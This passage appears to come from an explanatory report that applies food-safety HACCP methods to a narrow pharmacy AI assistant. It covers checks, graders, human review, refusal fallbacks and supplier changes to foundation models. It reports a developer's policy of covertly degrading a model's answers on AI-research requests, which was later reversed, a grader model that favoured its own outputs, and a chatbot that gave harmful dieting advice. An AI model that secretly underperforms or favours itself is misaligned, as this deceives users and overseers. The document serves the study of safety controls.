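The same filter did much worse on planted instructions than on the violations it was built to detect. A wrong dose would probably be even harder for it to detect, since "eight times a day" contains nothing offensive. Filter performance also varies by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts that asked for misinformation, and one classifier flagged fewer than 10% of those in Igbo, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30–50%. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that only a few struck a reasonable balance between missing harmful content and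 blocking safe content.

Source checks are worst at catching omissions. Across Fox and colleagues' eight basic designs, the judge scored the flawed note below the unflawed version 79–94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Both methods in the table do better because they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The pharmacy's list of compulsory warnings would work the same way, and someone would have to write it only once.

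False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are wrong and the pharmacy's check performs as well as Llama Guard's better set of figures. The check blocks 170 of the 200 wrong answers, but it also blocks 882 of the 9,800 good ones, so about five out of six blocked answers were fine. That may be tolerable if a blocked customer sees "please ask our pharmacist", but much less so if one pharmacist has to review all 1,052 blocked answers.

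### Human reviewers and over-trust

Many builders rely on a person to catch the software's errors, and people do catch many of them. According to the review *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 messages, while two automated checks found them in 43 and 36. The study had no reference answers, so some of the physicians' extra flags may have been preferences rather than errors. But most of the difference was in clinical reasoning, where physicians should have an advantage.

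*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that listed a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false details, but the least experienced physician left them in.

A fluent draft can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting contrary information, and notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced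 readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures should not be applied to real clinics.

That experiment used images and a category label. The evidence on generated advice comes from a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI literacy training. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites this trial and recommends that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. This makes sense for a diagnosis but less for a drafted note, because a doctor who writes the note first no longer needs the draft.

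Most answers from the pharmacy's assistant are read only by the customer, who is asking because they know less about medicines than any of these reviewers.

### How much error remains after several checks

If an application has several checks and their misses are independent, the residual error rate is

initial error rate × miss rate of check 1 × miss rate of check 2 × …

If 2% of answers are initially wrong and two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 2% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% of answers are still wrong after both checks, or two in 10,000. Independent here means that the second check is as good at catching the errors the first one missed as it is at catching errors in general. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds nothing, and 2% × 0.1 = 0.2% of answers are still wrong. The calculation should therefore use the second check's miss rate on the errors that got past the first.

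The 2% figure is a round number that is roughly realistic for unsupported statements. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, which found that 1.47% were unsupported and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The rates for whole notes would be higher. If 1.47% of sentences are unsupported and errors fall independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one unsupported sentence.

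The measured error rate also depends on how errors are counted. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors in notes from three commercial products, used AI models to confirm or reject possible errors. Changing only the instruction to those models moved the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

The 10% miss rates are optimistic for omissions. With the better of Fox and colleagues' two methods, which misses 63%, and a physician who misses 70%, the formula gives 2% × 0.63 × 0.70, or about 0.9%, so nearly half the errors would remain even if the misses were independent.

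### Whether misses are independent

Engineers have wrongly assumed before that failures would be independent. In a 1986 experiment described by Amoei and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

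Language models behave similarly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to source checking. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of those 51 errors are arguable.

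Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using another company's model for the second check is therefore not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper type of automated judge also went wrong in the same places as language models.

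Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. How close this is to independence depends on the models' error rates. Two independent checkers would share about 5% of their combined errors if each erred 10% of the time, and about 18% if each erred 30% of the time.

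A second check can also be useful without being independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the same model plus one by a different model caught more planted errors than two reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair caught only 56.7% of them, and it was one of the better pairings.

Checks probably need to use different methods or different evidence. Code that compares two numbers does not share a language model's weaknesses, but an error in the leaflet will affect both. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so using them as more independent checks would produce many more false alarms.

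A builder can measure the overlap, but this takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest running both checkers on the same cases and rejecting the pair if they err together more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For checkers with error rates of 7.5% and 9.5%, they calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Planting errors, as Fox and colleagues did, gives more information per case, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the model makes on its own.

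### The comparison with juice

The US juice rule requires processors to reduce the most resistant relevant pathogen by 99.999%. The table shows how many wrong answers would remain after different reductions for an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a month, 2% of them wrong. Each check misses 10% of wrong answers, and the third row uses Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.56.

| Control | Reduction | Wrong answers a month |
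| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 2,000 |
| Two checks that miss the same cases | 90% | 200 |
| Two checks with correlated misses | 94% | About 120 |
| Two independent checks | 99% | 20 |
| The reduction required for juice | 99.999% | 0.02, or one in about four years |

As with partial controls on food, matching the juice requirement would take five independent checks, and the evidence above suggests that finding five is unlikely.

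The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assistant. The juice figure refers to bacteria, and one bottle can contain thousands of them, so making it safe may require a large reduction. A wrong answer is a single event, and many wrong answers do no harm. Codex also requires reducing the hazard to an acceptable level, not by a particular percentage. Twenty errors a month may be acceptable if they only fail to mention that a tablet is best taken with food, but would not be if they led to dangerous overdoses.

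### Control points without critical ones

A sceptic could argue that a narrow application has many control points but no critical ones. UF/IFAS define a control point as any step where someone can control a relevant factor, whether or not that control is essential. The prompt, the source check and the human reviewer all reduce errors, but none does so enough for a severe hazard, and combining them reduces errors less than the formula predicts. UF/IFAS also warn that subjective controls, such as visual inspection, make difficult CCPs, and a reviewer's reading of a draft is a subjective control.

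This objection is valid against detection. For a dangerous overdose, a team that answered question 4 truthfully would have to answer no at the two checks. It could avoid this by treating the checks as a combination and listing both as CCPs, but together they would still have to reduce the hazard to an acceptable level.

Under the Codex decision tree, when no step can control a significant hazard, the company should modify the step, the process or the product. For a narrow application, that usually means narrowing it further, for example by looking up doses instead of generating them, or by refusing questions about infants. Defenders can reply that narrowing the task is the strongest control available, and that the builder of a general chatbot has much less room to do this.

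Narrowing an application is a design decision, but a CCP has to be a step in production. The code that enforces the decision is such a step, because it runs on every answer. The application can refuse to display any answer that lacks an approved dose sentence for the medicine in question. That check meets the definition of a CCP much better than a review by a second model would. If the narrowing goes far enough, the team might conclude that it needs no CCP. Codex allows this but requires the company to review the conclusion periodically.

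Each restriction on the application removes some of what the pharmacy wanted from a foundation model, and an assistant that only selects from approved texts is little more than a good search engine. A sensible compromise would use fixed text for doses and compulsory warnings and let the model write the explanation around them. The application would also have to block any other dose in that explanation, or the original hazard would return.

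The sceptic is still right about the rest of the explanation. The model might reassure a customer whose symptoms need a doctor, and a list of approved sentences can't prevent that. The builder can only filter, check and sample such text. These measures are useful, but they fit the "preventive control" category that US food law added in 2011 better than the definition of a CCP.

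## Critical limits, monitoring and corrective action

The pharmacy's assistant has one plausible CCP, the code that blocks any answer without an approved dose sentence. Its critical limit is simple: the sentence must match one on the approved list. Setting a limit for the explanation around the dose is harder because the model writes it freely. The team needs a measure that it can apply to every answer and that shows whether the text is safe.

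### Why food plants measure heat instead of bacteria

The temperature reading on the patty line is a proxy for a count of live bacteria, which would take too long. A good proxy is quick to measure, and experiments have already established how it relates to the hazard. Canneries, for example, continuously record the temperature inside the pressure cooker. According to the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods, if the record shows too little heat or time, the plant holds that load until someone decides what to do with it.

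A proxy's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the instrument measuring it. *False Negatives, Real Consequences* (Patruno, 2026) describes a cooked ham line where a sensor was miscalibrated for five hours while software approved the meat's internal temperature. Quality control staff found the mistake only after the ham had shipped.

For a narrow application, the slow measurement is an expert's judgement of the answer. *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade a summary of a patient's records, while a model took 22 seconds. Measuring faster is easy, but it is harder to show that the fast measurement changes with the hazard.

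### Source agreement, similarity and confidence

The most direct signal is whether the source material supports each statement. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that splits a hospital summary into statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's records for each one, and uses a language model to decide whether those facts support it. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements for a reference standard. On model-written summaries, the best version of the checker matched the standard for 92.7% of sentences, while clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. This comparison slightly favours the checker, because the standard was a majority vote, which removed individual clinicians' slips.

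The clinicians agreed mostly on statements they thought the records supported. Where at least one of the three thought the records did not support a statement, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. That figure is lower because a single dissenter was enough to put a statement in this group, but it still suggests that the clinicians seldom agreed on which statements were unsupported. The checker also cannot detect omissions, and it treats everything in the records as true.

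Retrieval scores take less computation. Search software often converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It then scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. A low score is a useful warning that the collection may contain no relevant leaflet. A builder might also use embeddings to measure how close the finished answer is to the leaflet.

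Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested that second use in a way that resembles setting a critical limit. Sinha chose a threshold that would flag 95% of several hundred answers known to contain errors. On three benchmarks of real model errors, the threshold caught about the intended share, but it also flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the sound answers. "Four times a day" and "eight times a day" are about the same subject, so their embeddings are likely to be very similar. Although the threshold met its guarantee for catching errors, a limit that rejects nearly every sound answer is not useful in practice.

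The same method worked perfectly on errors that Sinha created by swapping in answers to other questions. A builder who validated the check only on crude planted errors like these would have approved it. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, did much better than embeddings on one of the real benchmarks. It raised false alarms on 7% of sound answers but caught only 67% of the errors. All of these answers came from older models, and Sinha expects the errors of better models to be even closer in meaning to the source.

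The model's own confidence would be an excellent proxy if it were well calibrated. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines a well-calibrated model as one that is right about as often as its confidence implies, for example about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Models often overstate their confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test. The models were right only 16–29% of the time on that test, so the gap would probably be smaller on questions about leaflets.

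A builder can estimate a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each piece of a word, rather than from what it states, but this can mislead. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was very uncertain about the first piece of a wrong diagnosis, "Ant". Once it had written that, the remaining pieces were almost inevitable, so the average for the whole diagnosis was high, at 0.754. A builder can also ask the same question several times and count matching answers, but a model that has learned to associate fever mainly with flu will answer "flu" consistently, even when the patient's symptoms fit several illnesses equally well.

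### Another model's grade

Many builders have a second model grade the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies of this practice. In the 13 that reported how often the grader agreed with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If 2% of the pharmacy's answers are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the pharmacist 98% of the time and catches nothing. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

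κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the grader that passes everything scores 0. Ten studies in the review reported kappas between 0.59 and 0.88, and the one with 0.59 had raw agreement of 80%.

Graders do well on some narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used a model to sort a chatbot's answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a panel of ten models to check whether hospital summaries contained certain key facts. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model's grades for answers about eye problems with grades from a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee. The table shows the kappas.

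| Task | Grader and experts | One expert and others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting answers about surgery (*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*) | 0.85 | Not given |
| Finding key facts in a summary (*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of answers about eyes (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness of the same answers | 0.44 | 0.57 |

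Judging completeness is the only task here on which the grader did worse than a human colleague. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three models that graded answers to patients' questions. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the graders would have scored the complete one higher 49–66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the graders would have saved them almost no work. When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases.

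The panel that looked for key facts probably did better because it knew which facts to look for. The pharmacy's list of compulsory warnings has the same advantage. Software can use the list to check whether a warning is missing, while judging "completeness" in general still depends on expert opinion.

Graders are also unreliable for choosing between products. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors. The three general models then graded the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians about which tool was best, but on the full ranking the average correlation with the physicians was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its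 own answers. Combining the three graders gave −0.067. These correlations are rough, because a ranking of four tools can change a lot when two are nearly tied, as Claude and Gemini were for accuracy. OpenEvidence, which ranked first, also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

A builder cannot apply a standard correction to graders' scores, because some graders are too lenient and others too strict. The four graders in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were all more lenient than the stricter clinician. The panel of models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than the expert panels. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion, and cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.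 The pharmacy would therefore test separately how well its grader catches wrong doses, missing warnings and false reassurance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader validated on one model's answers may be wrong about another's.

### How many clean answers are enough

To validate any of these signals, the team has to estimate how often unsafe answers still reach customers. Suppose a share p of displayed answers is unsafe and pharmacists grade n of them. If the answers are independent and representative, the chance of finding no unsafe ones is (1 − p)^n, as with the chocolate bars. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the team needs a sample large enough that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance at that rate:

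(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 in 100, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.07, so the team needs 299 clean answers. For 1 in 1,000 it needs 2,995. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the team can estimate the number by dividing three by the rate. If one answer is unsafe, the requirement for 1 in 100 rises from 299 answers to 473.

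Independence matters because 299 rewordings of the same 30 questions are closer to 30 pieces of evidence than to 299. The formula also assumes that the grader catches every unsafe answer. If the grader catches only a share s of them, s × p replaces p, so with a grader that catches 67%, the test would need 446 clean answers instead of 299.

False alarms cause more trouble when errors are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a grader's raw count is generally a biased estimate and corrects it with the grader's own error rates. The correction amounts to

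true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

If 2% of answers are really wrong, a grader with GPT-4o-mini's figures from Sinha's test would flag 8.2% of all answers, and the formula would give the correct error rate, (8.2 − 7) / (67 − 7) = 2%. But Sinha's sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate ran from 3.4% to 13.7%. With the lower figure, the formula gives an error rate of 7.5%, and with the higher one it gives a negative number. The team therefore could not use the grader to distinguish an application that makes no errors from one that is wrong 7.5% of the time. For rare, severe hazards, people have to grade the answers, or the team has to measure the grader's false alarm rate far more precisely.

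### When the mix of users changes

A clean sample is evidence only about the kinds of questions it contained. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's customers ask about children, and 10% of the answers they get are unsafe, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. The overall rate is about 0.7%, which meets a limit of 1 in 100. In winter, 30% of the questions are about children with colds, and the rate rises to 3.1% even though the application has not changed.

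The original sample could easily have missed this, because only about 15 of its 299 answers would have concerned children, and 15 clean answers rule out only rates above about 18%. The team can reduce the problem by grading enough answers from each group and tracking changes in the mix of groups, but only for groups it has thought of.

The choice of questions also affects comparisons. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on questions from practising physicians, but by 14 points on questions from a standard benchmark. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, concluded from workshops and a literature review that controlled tests before release cannot account for real-world use. Its sources also reported a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring AI after release, so builders will find few established methods to follow.

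### Validation, monitoring and verification of one check

AI developers use "monitoring", "verification" and "validation" loosely. NIST counts any measurement after release as monitoring, and says one of its purposes is to "validate" that the system works as expected in real use. In HACCP, most of this measurement would count as verification.

Before launch, the team gathers evidence that the check would keep wrong doses from customers if it worked as designed. A pharmacist compares all 1,200 approved sentences with the leaflets. The team then asks the assistant 2,995 representative questions, and pharmacists look for wrong doses on the final screen, counting a correct sentence about the wrong medicine as a wrong dose. If they find none, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At 100,000 answers a month, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 wrong doses a month.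 The sample is therefore weaker evidence than the design, which allows code to insert only sentences that a pharmacist has read.

The code monitors every answer and records the medicine, the age group, the sentence it inserted and whether the answer passed. The team should also watch the share of answers that the check blocks. A jump from 5% to 9% in a day means something has changed, even if no customer has seen a wrong dose. The US advisory committee distinguishes critical limits from operational limits, which companies set for reasons other than safety. The pharmacy might want to block fewer than 10% of answers to avoid annoying customers, but it should not loosen the dose check to reach that target.

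Verification tests whether the check and its records can be trusted. Each week, staff might feed the check some answers with known wrong doses, much as a plant passes test pieces of metal through its metal detector. Each month, pharmacists might grade a random sample of displayed answers and confirm that the approved sentences match the current leaflets. Without these tests, the pharmacy could repeat the mistake on the ham line. If a software update accidentally made the check pass every answer, the log would show no failures, and staff could mistake this for good performance.

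As with temperature readings, a failed weekly test puts in doubt every answer given since the last test the assistant passed, which could be about 23,000 answers.

### Withholding, regenerating and handing over

After a deviation, a food company can hold the affected product while it decides what to do. An application has to act almost instantly because the customer is waiting, and the investigation can follow. The simplest action is to withhold the answer, which prevents harm from its content but leaves a customer without help whenever the alarm is false.

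When a draft fails a check, builders often prefer to have the model try again. This works if the error was random, but it can be dangerous on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose 90% of the drafts for a certain question are wrong, and the check misses 10% of wrong drafts and passes every good one. With one attempt, the customer has a 9% chance of seeing a wrong answer. If the application keeps regenerating until a draft passes, the chance rises to 47%, because most drafts are wrong and each new one could get past the check. The Peanut Corporation's staff did something similar when they had contaminated product retested until a result came back negative. A sensible plan would allow at most one retry and count the first failure as a deviation even if the second draft passes.

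The application can also repair the answer by deleting or rewriting the flagged claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared these methods on 916 flagged answers. Deletion reduced the measured errors most, while rewriting kept the most content. But a measure that counts only unsupported claims always favours deleting more text, and nobody tested which version was better for readers. In the pharmacy, deleting a correct warning that was flagged by mistake would create a dangerous omission. The application should therefore check for the compulsory warnings again after any repair.

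Another option is to pass the question to a person. Exam boards and researchers have long routed uncertain automated scores to a more reliable scorer, and *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence can be used to choose which scores to route. Using confidence this way is less risky than using it as a critical limit, provided that answers that aren't passed to a person still go through the other checks. But the pharmacy needs someone to receive the questions, because a customer who asks after the pharmacist has gone home will in effect get a refusal.

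### When refusal is unsafe

A food company can nearly always prevent a product from causing harm by not selling it, but an AI application that declines to answer may leave someone in danger. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at speed.

Researchers trained a small language model to predict whether a proposed action will lead to a situation from which no later action can recover and, if so, to substitute a safer action. In simulated driving, this model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best of five general models prompted to do the same job. They also tested a guardrail that could only refuse actions. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation, and it got no more cars safely to the goal than having no guardrail.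 Adding a separate recovery method helped little because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often reacted too late for any recovery to work.

In another test, the model gave written advice to a simulated driver who listened only when the advice sounded urgent. Training raised the success rate from 42.9% to 53.3%. This test is closer to the pharmacy's situation because the pharmacy's assistant can also only advise, but the driver was another language model and nearly half the runs still failed. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly, and nobody has one for customers taking medicines.

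The pharmacy can use the idea without the training. Suppose a parent types that a toddler has swallowed some paracetamol tablets and asks how many are safe. The dose check finds no approved sentence and blocks the answer. A message such as "I can't help with that" could delay treatment, because a child may seem well in the first hours after an overdose and the antidote works best if doctors give it early. The fallback should instead tell the parent to call emergency services or a poisons centre immediately.

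The application can include emergency advice in the fallback message it shows whenever it blocks an answer, so it does not have to recognise emergencies. A pharmacist can approve the wording in advance. Customers with harmless questions lose a few seconds reading it. But fallback messages need their own hazard analysis, since the people who see them may be the ones in the most trouble.

### Answers that people have already acted on

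Food companies put lot codes on their products so they can trace and recall a bad batch. This works best when the food spends time in warehouses and freezers. A customer who gets a wrong dose from an AI application may read it within seconds and take the tablets a minute later. A recall would usually come too late, so any hold has to happen before the answer appears.

A narrow application can log exactly which customers received a particular sentence, an advantage over a meat company, which rarely knows who ate a particular patty. To make corrections possible, the log has to include the versions of the model, the instructions and the leaflet, and a way to contact the customer. If the pharmacy discovers that an approved sentence has been wrong since Tuesday, it can send a correction to everyone who saw it and tell them what to do if they have already taken the medicine. It cannot reach anonymous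 customers, and keeping contact details alongside questions about people's health creates a privacy risk. One compromise is to let customers leave a phone number for safety corrections only.

Copies are harder to trace. A customer may forward the answer to a relative, and a doctor may paste a generated sentence into a patient's record. Chung and colleagues note that errors in health records can remain in old documents after clinicians correct them in newer ones. A checker that treats the records as true may retrieve the old error and use it to approve the same false statement in a later note.

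## The foundation model as a supplied ingredient

The pharmacy didn't make the model it uses and can't see how the supplier made it, but it is responsible for the application's output, much as a bakery that buys flour is responsible for its bread.

### What food makers ask of suppliers

Under the US federal regulation *§ 117.405 Requirement to establish and implement a supply-chain program* (eCFR), a factory needs such a programme for an ingredient if its hazard analysis has found a hazard that the supplier must control. A company that roasts its own peanuts controls *Salmonella* itself, but one that buys them roasted relies on the supplier to do so and must verify the supplier, through audits, tests or records, before using the nuts and periodically afterwards.

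Buyers also use certificates of analysis, in which a supplier reports test results for a batch. These can mislead, as the Peanut Corporation's false certificates did. According to Tablets & Capsules' *Considerations When Qualifying a Supplier*, makers of dietary supplements must qualify a supplier before relying on its certificates and must always test a dietary ingredient's identity.

The table compares these controls with what a builder usually gets from a model developer.

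| Food | Nearest equivalent for a foundation model | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification that limits what the ingredient may contain | Usage policy and technical documentation | They set no limit on errors |
| Certificate of analysis | System card, a report on the developer's tests of a new model | The tests do not cover the builder's task |
| Site audit | None that an ordinary builder can arrange | The builder has to trust the developer |
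| Lot code | Version name | The service can change under the same name |
| Notice of a change in supply | Retirement notice | The notice may be short |

System cards are still worth reading. In the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company then made the restriction visible. The policy would not have affected questions about cold remedies, but it shows that a developer can lower the quality of some answers without the application receiving an error message.

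The notice a provider gives before retiring a model determines how long builders have to replace it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. An earlier version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, gave six months. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires less. Its schedule nevertheless gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from October 2026 to January 2027.

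Builders who buy a model through an intermediary may face different retirement dates from those the developer sets. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4, six weeks before Anthropic retired it. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o customers in March 2026, according to Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. An automatic upgrade keeps the application running, but it can be worse for a safety team than an error, because customers may start receiving answers from a model nobody has validated for the task.

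### Tessa

Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when a supplier changes a product and the buyer does not reconsider its safety. Tessa began as a tool for preventing eating disorders. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit. The company Cass operated it.

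The researchers thought AI was not ready for these users, so the version they tested could only choose from prewritten responses, the fixed-answer control discussed for the pharmacy. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass added a question-and-answer feature in 2022 that let Tessa write its own answers using generative AI. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it.

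In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA at first dismissed her complaint and later deleted its denial, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

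An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders association sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa's advice to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it immediately. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen generated output months before the scandal, though its staff may not have realised it was generated.

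Whoever is right about the contract, NEDA seems to have had no working procedure for learning of a supplier's changes and deciding whether Tessa was still safe. A contract could have required Cass to get written approval for any change to how Tessa produced answers. NEDA could also have checked for unapproved changes with little effort by testing Tessa every week. A chatbot with fixed responses should only give answers from its list, so a single sentence not on the list would have revealed the upgrade.

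NEDA was also closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years, and had told volunteers that it would move towards automated support through Tessa. Thompson later said that people had conflated two separate decisions. Even so, some people who would have called the helpline were likely to try Tessa instead, and they may well have been more ill than the people the researchers designed it for. A hazard analysis depends on the product's expected consumers, so a change in users is reason enough to repeat it.

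### When a change requires a new analysis

The US preventive controls rule, quoted in Food Safety Magazine, requires a company to reanalyse its plan, or the relevant part, after a significant change that could create a new hazard or significantly increase a known one. The parallel rule for animal food, in LegalFix's *§ 507.50*, also requires reanalysis after new information about a hazard or, where appropriate, after an unanticipated safety problem. Even if none of these things happens, meat, seafood and juice plants must reanalyse their plans every year, and factories under the preventive controls rule must do so at least every three years.

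It can be hard to tell beforehand whether a change is significant, so Food Safety Magazine's *Reanalysis* recommends a procedure for reviewing all changes. Applications need this even more than factories do, because a small edit can alter a model's answers unexpectedly. For example, if customers complain that the pharmacy's assistant is long-winded and someone adds the instruction "keep answers under 50 words", the model may leave out useful warnings that are not on the compulsory list.

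| Change | What the pharmacy should re-examine |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | Every control that depends on the model, using a new sample of graded answers |
| Edited instructions | A fixed set of test questions, with pharmacists grading the answers that changed in substance |
| New edition of a leaflet | The approved dose sentences and compulsory warnings for that medicine |
| New safety filter at the developer | How often the model refuses, and what customers then see |
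| New group of users | The hazard analysis from the beginning |

Replacing the model does not affect the pharmacy's 1,200 approved dose sentences or the code that inserts them. But the model identifies the medicine and the age group and writes the explanation, so the pharmacy has to test those parts again. Repeating the test with 2,995 clean answers would take about 100 hours if a pharmacist needs two minutes to grade each one. The pharmacy can manage that within 60 days, but not after every edit to the instructions.

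OpenAI advises builders to run representative requests through both the old and the new model and compare the results. They have to do this, or at least save the old model's answers, before the developer shuts that model down. Settings can change too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which affects how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its interface. A builder who had validated an application at a low temperature would have to validate it again before moving to that version.

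Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Forced replacements would therefore happen roughly once a year, like the reanalysis in a meat or juice plant. The other changes in the table could happen at any time.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

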